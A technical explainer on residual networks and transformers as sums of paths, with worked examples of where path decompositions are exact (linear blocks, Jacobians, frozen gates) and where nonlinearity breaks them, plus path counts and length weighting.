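# Residual networks as ensembles of short paths, and explanation by summing paths

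## Residual connections, blocks and paths

A residual network is a neural network made of blocks that each add their output to their input. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to train very deep networks to classify images. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use it too. Because each block adds to its input, data can pass through the network along many paths, some through nearly every block and some through very few. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed treating the network as the collection of these paths, and argued that the collection behaves much like an ensemble of smaller networks. Researchers who study the inner workings of transformers later rewrote those networks in a similar way to explain what they compute.

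### The residual block

A neural network transforms a vector, that is, a list of numbers, in a series of layers. Training sets the numerical weights that fix what each layer does. In a plain network every layer takes the output of the layer before it and nothing else, so three layers f₁, f₂ and f₃ applied to an input y₀ give

y₃ = f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))).

If f₂ throws away some detail of the image, f₃ has no way of getting it back. A residual block has the form

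yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁),

where yᵢ₋₁ is the vector that enters the block and yᵢ the vector that leaves it. The first term on the right is the skip connection, which carries the input around fᵢ unchanged. In an image network fᵢ typically holds two or three convolutions (layers that apply the same small filter all over the image), along with normalization steps and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The ReLU makes fᵢ nonlinear: its output for the sum of two vectors is not, in general, the sum of its outputs for each vector alone.

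Kaiming He and colleagues used skip connections to address a problem with plain networks, in which adding layers increased the error. Their 34-layer plain network misclassified 28.54% of the validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compared with 27.94% for their 18-layer one. The deeper network should have done at least as well, because it could copy the 18 layers and let the other 16 pass their input along unchanged. Overfitting could not explain the result, since the deeper network also had a higher error on the training images. With skip connections, which added no parameters, the error was 25.03% for 34 layers and 27.88% for 18. They hypothesized that training can push fᵢ towards zero more easily than it can make a stack of nonlinear layers reproduce its own input.

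### The residual stream

Apply the block equation over and over, and the output of an n-block network comes out as

yₙ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + … + fₙ(yₙ₋₁).

The running sum at any depth is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses that name and compares the stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each block takes its input from the stream ("reads") and adds its result back ("writes"), and that result stays in the stream for all later blocks unless one of them subtracts it.

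The sum is exact only if the skip connection leaves the vector unchanged and nothing is applied to the total afterwards. The 2015 design did not meet the second condition, because it applied a ReLU after each addition. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) moved the ReLU and the normalization to the front of fᵢ. Error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, fell from 6.61% to 6.37% with 110 layers and from 5.93% to 5.46% with 164. Changing the skip connection did far more harm than applying a ReLU after the addition. Halving both terms of the block equation raised the 110-layer network's error to 12.35%, and when only the skip connection was halved, training failed. Even in the improved design, a few blocks change the size of the vector, so their skip connections must apply a matrix.

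Transformer designers face the same choice over layer normalization, a rescaling step that stabilizes training. Post-norm designs apply it to the total after each addition, while pre-norm designs apply it inside fᵢ. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) points out that pre-norm preserves a more explicit stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that modern language models consistently normalize before each block. In this respect, the additive picture fits them better than it fits the image networks of 2015.

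A network can also have more than one stream. Hyper-connections keep several in parallel, typically no more than four according to *GHC* (2026), and a mixing matrix recombines them from block to block. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that some frontier language models have adopted designs of this family. Such a network still has paths, but even a path that skips every block may change the input unless the mixing matrix is fixed to the identity, as it is in one simplified variant.

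### Paths and ablation

The usual case for residual connections, which *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) repeats for a recent language model, is that they give every block a direct path to the output. Two blocks are enough to see all the paths there are. Substituting the equation for the first block into the equation for the second gives

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

At each block the data can go around by the skip connection or through f, and two such choices make four paths:

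- skip both blocks, so that y₀ reaches the output as it was;
- go through f₁ and skip f₂;
- skip f₁ and go through f₂;
- go through f₁ and then f₂, the only route that a plain two-layer network has.

A path runs from input to output, going through or skipping each block. Its length, or order, is the number of blocks it goes through, so the four paths here have lengths 0, 1, 1 and 2. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths.

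Dividing the output among the paths is harder than listing them, because some paths share a term in the equation. The path that skips every block contributes y₀, and the path through f₁ alone contributes f₁(y₀). The two paths through f₂ share the term f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)). Because f₂ is nonlinear, this term does not in general split into one part due to y₀ and another due to f₁(y₀).

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablation, which means removing it, or replacing its output with a fixed value, and measuring what changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on some other input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the network's internal values away from those it normally produces, in which case the damage may be less informative about the component than it seems. Residual blocks are still well suited to ablation.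 Setting fᵢ to zero makes yᵢ equal yᵢ₋₁, so the skip connection still carries the stream and half of the paths survive, whereas deleting a layer from a plain network breaks its only path. Veit and colleagues based much of their case on deletions of this kind.

### Ensembles

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose outputs are averaged. For example, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained K language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. They then averaged the models' scores for each possible next word. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares this method with averaging the models' probabilities. In 2015, He and colleagues won the ImageNet classification contest with an average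 of several residual networks.

The usual mark of an ensemble is that its accuracy changes smoothly with the number of members, with each new member helping less than the one before. Kim and colleagues found that the part of the loss (the error measure that training reduces) which more members could still remove shrinks at close to 1/K, where K is the number of members. Two members leave about half as much of this removable loss as one, and four leave about a quarter. Dropping one member out of many therefore raises the loss only slightly.

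Paths do not meet the definition of an ensemble, because they share blocks, training adjusts them all at once, and no step of the computation averages them. Veit and colleagues grant that residual networks are "not strict ensembles", but they claim that losing paths affects a network's accuracy the way losing members affects an ensemble's. The likeness may be limited, because an ensemble gains from disagreement among its members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that language models disagree less the more training they share, and the paths of one network share all of it.

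### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. The token embedding is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each position in the text has its own residual stream, which starts as the table's vector for the token at that position.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head uses its QK matrix to compute weights over that position and the earlier ones, called its attention pattern. It then transforms the vectors at those positions with its OV matrix, takes their weighted sum, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function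 to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

In a pre-norm model, layer normalization comes before each of these steps. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes it nonlinear, because the divisor depends on the whole stream vector at that position. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the last stream vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

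Elhage and colleagues use "residual block" for an attention layer together with the MLP that follows it. But each of the two adds its own output to the stream, so each is a residual block in the sense of the equation above, and a single transformer layer has the four paths of a two-block network. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) splits a linearized layer this way, into a bypass, an attention-only path, an MLP-only path and a mixed path. When considering only attention, one can count individual heads instead, so that a path's length is the number of heads it goes through. The direct path goes from embedding to unembedding without passing through any head or MLP. It moves no information between positions, so it can only supply statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

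### The Jacobian

Much of the evidence about paths concerns sensitivities, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of all its sensitivities, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry is the change in that output divided by the change in that input, when the input change is very small. If raising the third input by 0.01 raises the fifth output by 0.02, the entry in row 5 and column 3 is about 2.

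The Jacobian of a residual block is I + Jᵢ, where Jᵢ is the Jacobian of fᵢ and the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection. The Jacobian of a stack of blocks is the product of these matrices. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) writes this product as I plus a remainder that collects every path through at least one block. Training uses the same derivatives, running back from the error at the output. He and colleagues (2016) pointed out that, because of the identity term, part of the training signal reaches every block without passing through any weights. A Jacobian describes only small changes around one particular input, so it may not predict the effects of large changes, such as deleting a block.

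An analysis can give very different results depending on which paths it counts. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) examines the depth at which the patches of a picture of a dog come to represent the word "dog" in a 743-billion-parameter language model that receives images through a small trained adapter. One method multiplies the stream vector at a given layer directly by the unembedding, which follows the skip connections to the end and ignores all the blocks in between. By this measure, "dog" starts to score highest only in the middle layers. The other method differentiates each word's final logit with respect to the same stream vector, which includes the effects of all the remaining layers to first order. By this measure, the patches read as "dog" from layer 12.

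### Two questions

Veit and colleagues concluded that the short paths matter most, at least in training image networks. A deep network has far more paths than anyone could inspect, so the path view would be of little use if they all mattered about equally.

For transformers with one layer of attention heads and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues claim that each path's term can be understood by itself and that the terms add up to the model's behavior. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who work on image networks, call the path view "structural rather than functional" in *Do ResNets Route?*. They point out that switching off some blocks leaves a smaller nonlinear network, and they found that the sum of the outputs of all these smaller networks was far from the full network's output.

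## How a product of blocks becomes a sum of paths

### Linear blocks

If every block in a residual network is linear, the output is exactly a sum with one term for each path. A linear block multiplies its input by a matrix, so fᵢ(x) = Aᵢx, and the block equation becomes yᵢ = (I + Aᵢ)yᵢ₋₁. A stack of n such blocks multiplies the input by

(I + Aₙ) … (I + A₂)(I + A₁).

Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so one can multiply out the brackets as in ordinary algebra. Two blocks give

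(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁,

with a term for each of the four paths. For n blocks, multiplying out means picking either I or Aᵢ from every bracket, and each way of picking is a path that skips some blocks and goes through the rest. There is therefore one term for every subset of the blocks. Within a term the matrices keep the network's order, with the latest block on the left, because A₂A₁ and A₁A₂ are in general different matrices.

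Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, write out this sum for a whole linear network, including the embedding and unembedding. Each path has its own matrix, which maps the input to the logits. They suggest measuring a path's importance by the size of the product of its block matrices. This works for linear networks because the product is the same for every input.

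A stream that holds a single number shows the arithmetic. Let three blocks multiply their input by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and let the input be 1. Running the network gives 1.5 × 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.32. The paths give:

- length 0: 1
- length 1: 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4
- length 2: (0.5 × −0.2) + (0.5 × 0.1) + (−0.2 × 0.1) = −0.1 + 0.05 − 0.02 = −0.07
- length 3: 0.5 × −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.01

The total is 1 + 0.4 − 0.07 − 0.01 = 1.32, as it should be.

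Removing one path does not change the terms of the others. Deleting the second block removes four paths, whose terms are −0.2, −0.1, −0.02 and −0.01. These add up to −0.33, so the output rises by 0.33, to 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65. In a linear network, an ablation therefore measures exactly the sum of the path terms it removes.

The expansion also explains why weakening the skip connections harms training. If each skip connection multiplies the stream by s, a path's term picks up a factor of s for every block the path skips. In their 2016 paper, He and colleagues used this factor to explain the harm when s is below 1. Their 110-layer network has 54 blocks, so with s = 0.5 the path that skips all of them carries 0.5⁵⁴ of the input, less than one part in 10¹⁶.

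Most real layers also add a constant vector, called a bias. The sum is still exact, but it gains paths that start at a block instead of at the input, because each bias enters the stream at its own block and can then go through or around each later block.

### Where nonlinear blocks break the sum

Multiplying out relies on the rule A₂(u + v) = A₂u + A₂v. Nonlinear functions do not obey this rule, so the term that the two paths through f₂ share does not in general split:

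f₂(x + f₁(x)) ≠ f₂(x) + f₂(f₁(x)).

A single ReLU is enough to show it. Let f₁(x) = −2x, let f₂ be the ReLU, and let the input be 1. The first block adds −2, which takes the stream to −1. The ReLU turns −1 into 0, so the second block adds nothing and the output is −1. Now suppose that each path contributed a composed function, meaning the result of applying the blocks on that path to the input, one after another, with all other paths ignored:

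- skip both blocks: 1
- go through f₁ only: −2
- go through f₂ only: ReLU(1) = 1
- go through f₁, then f₂: ReLU(−2) = 0

These add up to 0, but the network's output is −1. The error comes from the two paths through f₂, which contribute 1 to the sum. In the network, the input's 1 and the first block's −2 are added before they reach the ReLU, which receives −1 and outputs 0.

The sum of the four composed functions sometimes equals the network's output. With f₁(x) = 2x, both are 6, because the numbers that reach the ReLU, 1 and 2, have the same sign. The ReLU of a sum equals the sum of the separate ReLUs exactly when no two of the numbers have opposite signs. A real block contains thousands of ReLUs, and the contributions are very unlikely to agree in sign at every one.

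### Four statements about paths

People who write about residual networks make at least four different claims about paths, which are easy to confuse. The table gives each one for two blocks, with its value in the ReLU example. Jᵢ is the Jacobian of fᵢ, as before.

| Claim | For two blocks | In the example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is a tree of paths | y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) | 1 − 2 + ReLU(1 − 2) = −1 | Exact, but not a sum of path terms |
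| The final stream is a sum of block outputs | y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) | 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 | Exact, with one term per block |
| The Jacobian is a sum over paths | I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁ | 1 − 2 + 0 + 0 = −1 | Exact, for sensitivities |
| The output is a sum of composed functions | y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)) | 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 = 0 | False in general |

**The tree.** Veit and colleagues obtained their "unraveled view" by substituting the block equation into itself until only y₀ was left. Three blocks give

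y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

Drawn as a tree, this expansion has one copy of f₃, two of f₂ and four of f₁, and all copies of a block share the same weights. The input y₀ appears eight times, once for each path. Veit and colleagues label the paths with binary codes, so that 101 means going through f₁, skipping f₂ and going through f₃. The substitution also works for nonlinear blocks, so the tree always gives the network's exact output. But the sum has only four terms for the eight paths, because four paths meet inside f₃ and two others meet inside the copy of f₂ that is outside f₃.

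"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" describes the input of block i as a mixture from 2ⁱ⁻¹ configurations of the earlier blocks. But a block receives a single vector, and from the third block on, this vector does not in general split into one part per configuration.

The tree is still useful, because it gives each path a separate copy of the input that one can change. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, write the two-block tree as a function of four inputs. In the notation used here it is

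x₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂ + f₁(x₃)),

which equals the network's output when all four inputs are the same. Changing x₃ alone changes what flows along the path through both blocks and nothing else. In the ReLU example, changing x₃ from 1 to 0 raises the output from −1 to 0. Changing x₂ from 1 to 0 has no effect, since the ReLU then receives −2. Changing both has no effect either, since the ReLU then receives 0. The separate effects are 1 and 0, and the joint effect is 0, so the effect of changing one path depends on what flows along another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also write that residual networks "naturally decompose into a sum of paths". Taken literally, that is more than their own formula provides.

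**The sum of block outputs** underlies the residual stream and has n + 1 terms for n blocks. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the number of paths in the forward computation grows only linearly with depth, and they use the exponential count only for gradients. Veit and colleagues count 2ⁿ paths because they include every route through the tree, whether or not it has its own term.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on transformers, argues that this sum is of little use to researchers. Adding a vector v to the stream at some depth changes the inputs and outputs of all later blocks, so the final stream does not simply change by v. Deleting a block also changes what later blocks output. In the ReLU example, the three terms are 1, −2 and 0. Subtracting the first block's −2 from the output suggests that the network would give 1 without that block. It actually gives 2, because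 the ReLU then receives 1 and adds 1 to the stream.

The note adds that even a plain network satisfies an equation of this kind if the last layer's output has a weight of 1 and every earlier output has a weight of 0. This is correct, so the equation alone cannot justify treating a network as linear. But the comparison seems a little unfair, because all the weights in a residual network are 1, which at least lets us say how much each block contributed to the final stream on a given input.

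A normalization step between the stream and the logits adds a complication, because normalizing terms separately and then adding them does not give the same result as normalizing their sum. *Revisiting Vision Transformer from the View of Path Ensemble* (2023) rewrites an image transformer with N layers as N + 1 parallel paths, each computing its own standard deviation. According to the paper, the rewritten network is equivalent to the original only if the paths share one standard deviation.

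**The sum for the Jacobian.** By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack is (I + Jₙ) … (I + J₁), which expands exactly as in the linear case. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) groups the 2ⁿ terms by length: the identity, then the sum of all Jᵢ, then the sum of all products JⱼJᵢ with i before j, and so on up to the product of all n.

This sum is exact for any differentiable blocks, but the matrices in it still carry the nonlinearity. Jᵢ is the derivative of fᵢ at the stream vector that block i receives, which depends on the input and all the earlier blocks, so changing the input can change the path terms. In the ReLU example, an input of 1 gives the terms 1, −2, 0 and 0. With an input of −1, the first block adds 2, the ReLU receives 1, and the terms become 1, −2, 1 and −2. The Jacobian, which is their sum, changes from −1 to −2. Extrapolating from 1 to −1 with the Jacobian at 1 therefore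 gives an output of 1, while the network's actual output is 2.

Path terms in the Jacobian can also cancel. At an input of 1, the sizes of the terms add up to 3, but the Jacobian has size 1. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) separates the Jacobian of a pre-norm transformer into the identity, the single-block terms and all longer products, and warns that the other terms may cancel part or all of the identity's contribution. Kaiming He and colleagues had thought complete cancellation unlikely, because the other terms would have to sum to −1 for every example in a training batch. Their argument does not rule out partial cancellation, or cancellation on single examples.

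One can also group the terms by the kind of block they contain. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* splits a single transformer layer into direct, attention-only, MLP-only and mixed paths, and extends this split to several layers, where the mixed group also includes paths that go from an MLP to attention in a later layer. One can compute each group's total without listing its paths. The direct path is the identity. Setting the attention Jacobians to zero leaves the direct and MLP-only paths, so subtracting the identity gives the MLP-only total. Setting the MLP Jacobians to zero gives the attention-only total in the same way. Subtracting these three totals from the full product gives the mixed total.

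A post on the online forum LessWrong wrote a one-layer transformer as (MLP + Id) ∘ (Att + Id), where Id returns its input unchanged and ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. The post then expanded this to MLP ∘ Att + MLP + Att + Id, which is an easy mistake to make because it looks like ordinary algebra. It gave a similar formula for any number of layers, with a term for every chain of components. Its author hoped to describe a circuit (a part of the network that carries out some task) as a small number of these chains.

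One commenter first took the formula to be equivalent to the sum of block outputs, but after rereading the post pointed out that MLP ∘ (Att + Id) is not MLP ∘ Att + MLP, because the MLP is nonlinear. Attention doesn't distribute over a sum either, because an attention head's pattern depends on the stream. The commenter said that both the tree and the sum of block outputs hold, and the author added a notice that the math was wrong.

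The author also asked what use the tree is if the output is not the sum of its paths. The commenter replied that researchers can intervene on the tree to find out which paths a behavior depends on, and that Veit and colleagues had found the long paths mostly unnecessary. This defense of the tree seems right to me, but it makes the value of the path view depend on experiments rather than on the algebra.

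Nonlinear networks do have an exact sum with one term per subset of blocks. Its terms are not compositions of the blocks' functions but interaction coefficients, which Yan and colleagues compute by running the network with blocks switched off.

### Holding the gates fixed

One can write ReLU(z) = g × z, where the gate g is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one runs the network on some input, records all the gates, and from then on treats them as constants. This is an example of freezing. The blocks are now linear and the sum over paths is exact again. In the ReLU example the gate is 0, because the ReLU received −1, and the four paths give

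1 − 2 + (0 × 1) + (0 × −2) = −1.

These are the same four numbers as in the Jacobian, because the slope of a ReLU equals its gate. This is not true of nonlinear functions in general. For f(z) = z² at z = 3, multiplying z by 3 reproduces the output of 9, but the slope is 6. Holding that factor fixed at 3 therefore gives the correct output but only half the correct sensitivity to z.

A weakness of the frozen sum as an account of single paths is that all the paths together set the gate. In this example, the path through f₂ alone has a term of 0, although it adds 1 to the ReLU's input, which would open the gate by itself. The gate is closed because the path through f₁ adds −2. If f₁ were −0.5x, with f₂ and the network's input unchanged, the ReLU would receive 0.5, the gate would open, and the path through f₂ alone would have a term of 1.

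The same method works for single neurons. Veit and colleagues mention that one can unravel an ordinary network neuron by neuron, and all its paths then have the same length. For ReLU networks, *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) proves that a description by paths defines the same function as the usual description by layers. Each path has a weight product and an activation. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) gives the simplest case, a path from neuron u through v to w, whose weight product is the weight from u to v times the weight from v to w. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines the activation as 1 if all the hidden neurons on the path are active and 0 otherwise. The output of a network without biases is a sum over all paths, in which each path contributes the input value at its start times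 its weight product times its activation.

In this arrangement, the weight products depend only on the weights, which are fixed after training, while the activations also depend on the input. If small changes to an input flip no gate, then near that input the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant.

This scheme also covers residual networks. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) shows that a ReLU network with b skippable blocks contains 2ᵇ plain subnetworks, and that joining their lists of neuron paths gives the list for the whole network. Each block-level path therefore consists of many neuron paths. For example, a network might have two skippable one-layer blocks between unskippable input and output layers, with 10 input values and 10 neurons in each hidden layer. By the paper's formula, 100 neuron paths reach a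 given output neuron by skipping both blocks, 1,000 by going through only the first, 1,000 by going through only the second, and 10,000 by going through both.

### The Residual Expansion Theorem

Frozen gates give an exact sum for one input at a time. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, instead look for a sum whose terms are functions of the input, so that the network doesn't have to be run first to record its gates. They multiply F(x) in each block by a residual scale λ, so that the block computes x + λF(x), and expand the whole stack in powers of λ.

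Two blocks are enough to see where the terms come from. Let z be the vector that enters the stack. The first block gives z + λF₁(z), and the second then gives

z + λF₁(z) + λF₂(z + λF₁(z)).

If λ is small, the input to F₂ is close to z, and a Taylor expansion (an approximation from the derivatives at a nearby point) gives

F₂(z + λF₁(z)) = F₂(z) + λF₂′(z)F₁(z) + O(λ²).

Here F₂′(z) is the Jacobian of F₂ at z, and O(λ²) stands for everything that shrinks at least as fast as λ². Putting this back into the output of the second block gives

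z + λ[F₁(z) + F₂(z)] + λ²F₂′(z)F₁(z) + O(λ³).

To extend this to n blocks, suppose that the formula holds for the first n − 1. Expanding Fₙ around z in the same way adds Fₙ(z) to the λ terms and adds Fₙ′(z)Fᵢ(z) to the λ² terms for every earlier block i. The result is the Residual Expansion Theorem:

z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + O(λ³),

where the first sum runs over all blocks and the second over all pairs with i before j. Dherin and Munn assume that the layer after the stack is a matrix plus a constant, so the same expansion holds for the network's output. A transformer with a final layer normalization does not meet that assumption.

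The λ² term replaces the F₂(F₁(z)) in the false sum of composed functions. Dherin and Munn note that the two blocks are "not simply composed", because the Jacobian of the later block acts on the output of the earlier one. The difference can be large. For example, if F₁(x) = −2x, F₂(x) = x² and z = 1, then F₂(F₁(1)) is 4, while F₂′(1)F₁(1) is 2 × (−2) = −4. With λ = 0.1, the network's output is 0.864. The theorem's terms up to λ² give 1 − 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.86, while the sum of composed functions, with λ applied at each block, gives 0.904.

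In this example, the expansion leaves out one term, 4λ³. This term is 0.004 at λ = 0.1 but 4 at λ = 1, the value in an ordinary residual network. At λ = 1, the terms up to λ² give −4, while the network gives 0. The remainder O(λ³) is small only if λ is small enough for the number of blocks and the size of their derivatives. Because the number of terms at each order grows with depth, Dherin and Munn propose reducing the residual scale in deeper networks.

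The remainder contains all the paths of length three or more, along with terms that are not paths. With three blocks, the only path of length three contributes the term F₃′(z)F₂′(z)F₁(z). The λ³ part of the expansion has four other terms, which come from second derivatives. One combines the outputs of F₁ and F₂ inside F₃, and the other three each use the output of one block twice. So from λ³ onwards, the power of λ no longer gives the length of a path. Dherin and Munn call the higher orders much harder to describe and interpret.

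They present the theorem as a proof of the ensemble view, in which adding blocks adds members to the ensemble. The formula does contain more models as blocks are added, but it evaluates every Fᵢ and every derivative at z, the first block's input. In the running network, a late block receives z plus the outputs of all earlier blocks, and this sum may be far from z. The Jacobian sum avoids this problem because it uses the derivatives at the vectors the blocks actually received, but it gives sensitivities rather than the output.

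ReLU blocks, which Dherin and Munn use in their experiments, raise a further difficulty. A Taylor expansion around z treats every gate as if z were the block's input. In the earlier example with f₁(x) = −2x, a ReLU and an input of 1, that gate is open. For λ below 0.5, the ReLU receives a positive number and the expansion up to λ² is exact. At λ = 1, the ReLU receives −1 and its gate closes. The output is then −1, but the expansion gives 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. Higher orders cannot correct this error, because the second and higher derivatives of a ReLU at 1 are all zero.

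## How the number of paths grows and which lengths carry weight

### Counting the paths

Of the 2ⁿ paths through n blocks, the number of length k is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), which counts the ways to choose k blocks out of n:

C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!).

The 110-layer image network that Veit and colleagues studied has 54 blocks, so it has 2⁵⁴ paths, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. One path skips every block, 54 go through one block, 1,431 go through two and 24,804 go through three. The count peaks at half the depth, with almost 2 × 10¹⁵ paths through 27 blocks, and then falls symmetrically. Veit and colleagues point out that more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. In a network of n blocks, the number of paths through k blocks grows roughly as nᵏ/k! when k is small. Doubling the number of blocks therefore doubles the number of paths through one block and roughly quadruples the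 number through two, but it squares the total.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, count the paths of a transformer made only of attention layers. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the H heads or skips the layer. With L layers this gives (1 + H)ᴸ paths, of which C(L, k)Hᵏ go through k heads. These are value paths, meaning that they follow the information that heads copy with their OV matrices. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹² of them, about 2.3 × 10¹³:

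| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 11 | 8.9 × 10¹² |
| 12 | 8.9 × 10¹² |

Long paths make up a larger share of the total here than in the image network, because 12 of the 13 options at each layer are heads. Just over three quarters of all paths go through 11 or 12 heads.

Value paths leave out how one head can change where a later head attends. An attention score depends on two stream vectors, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. If the first layer's attention patterns are fixed, each vector is a sum of 13 terms at the second layer, so a single second-layer score has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues write out this expansion for two-layer models.

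Adding an MLP to each layer doubles the options per layer to 26, because a path can go through the MLP or skip it. The 12-layer model then has 26¹² routes, about 9.5 × 10¹⁶. Because the MLPs are nonlinear, these routes do not each have their own term in the sum. The count also depends on what is treated as a block. If each attention layer and each MLP counts as one block, the same model has 24 blocks and only 2²⁴ paths, about 17 million.

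### Weighing the paths by length

Long paths can be very numerous and still matter little if each one contributes almost nothing. To see how the two effects combine, suppose that all blocks are linear and that each one multiplies the size of a vector by the same factor a, called its gain. A path of length k then multiplies the input's size by aᵏ, and all the paths of that length together have the weight

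C(n, k)aᵏ.

The weights of all lengths add up to (1 + a)ⁿ. Dividing each length's weight by this total gives its share, and the shares follow the binomial distribution that results from including each block in a path independently with probability a/(1 + a). The mean length is therefore na/(1 + a), and the standard deviation is √(na)/(1 + a). With a gain of 1, the weights equal the path counts and the mean is n/2. A smaller gain lowers the mean.

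For example, with 54 blocks and a gain of 0.25, the weighted mean path length is 10.8 and the standard deviation is 2.9, so lengths within two standard deviations of the mean run from about 5 to 17. Paths of length 27 are about 20,000 times as numerous as paths of length 11, but each goes through 16 more blocks, which makes its weight about 4 billion times smaller. The single path through all 54 blocks has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻³³.

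The gain of 0.25 is only an illustration. It reproduces the range of 5 to 17 blocks that Veit and colleagues measured in their trained network, but many other gains would not, so the match is not evidence for the model. A better reason to take the model seriously is that they found the gradient along a single path falls roughly exponentially with the path's length, as a constant gain would predict.

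Real blocks have different gains. If block i has gain aᵢ, the weighted mean length is the sum of aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ) over all blocks, so the paths that carry most of the weight can go through the same few strong blocks and rarely through the others. With attention heads, a path goes through at most one of the H heads in each layer. If each head has gain a, the paths through k heads have total weight C(L, k)(Ha)ᵏ. In the model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the mean length would be 4.5 if each head had a gain of 0.05, although most paths go through 11 or 12 heads.

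### Why weight is not contribution

These weights are upper limits. A product of matrices can stretch a vector by at most the product of their separate maximum stretches, and the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. In the example with 54 blocks, the weights add up to 1.25⁵⁴, or about 171,000. The output can be that many times as large as the input only if every path's term points in the same direction.

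Changing only the signs of the multipliers can change which path lengths contribute most to the output. Suppose that the stream is a single number and that 27 of the blocks multiply it by 0.25 and the other 27 by −0.25. The sizes are the same as before, so the weights still peak at lengths 10 and 11. But the output is (1.25 × 0.75)²⁷, or about 0.175, times the input. The terms of each odd length cancel exactly. The totals for lengths 0, 2, 4 and 6 are 1, −1.69, 1.37 and −0.71, and later totals keep shrinking in absolute value. Length 2 has the largest total in absolute value, while the total for length 10 is only −0.08.

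In a stream with many dimensions, terms can also point in unrelated directions, so that they neither reinforce nor cancel systematically. The squares of their sizes then add, and the total of N equal-sized terms is only √N times as large as one term. For 54 blocks with a gain of 0.25, the output would be about 5 times the size of the input, and the mean path length would be 3.2 when weighted by squared size, compared with 10.8 when weighted by size. The same gains can therefore produce very different outputs and dominant lengths, so multiplying the number of paths by their average size is not enough to determine which paths matter.

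### How normalization favors short paths

Littwin and Wolf gave the first theoretical account of these weights in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), which came out in the same year as the path view. For a network of p layers in which a path can skip any layer but the first, they find that the weight of paths of length r is proportional to C(p − 1, r − 1)βʳ. The factor β has the same role as the gain a and depends on the network's width, the fraction of open ReLU gates and the overall scale of its weights.

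As depth increases, the weight concentrates in a narrow band of path lengths around β/(1 + β) of the full depth. In a 100-layer network, the band is centered near length 9 for β = 0.1, 33 for β = 0.5 and 67 for β = 2. Under a common initialization scheme, β equals the fraction of open gates, which is below 1, so at the start of training the band lies below half the depth.

Littwin and Wolf also claim that the band moves towards longer paths during training. They attribute this mainly to batch normalization, which divides each feature by its standard deviation over a batch of training examples and then multiplies it by a learned scale. When the learned scales grow, β grows too. They argue that the scales grow once the short paths have learned what they can and the training signal comes mostly from longer paths. This would explain how a residual network can be as easy to train as a shallow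 one at first and still benefit from its depth later.

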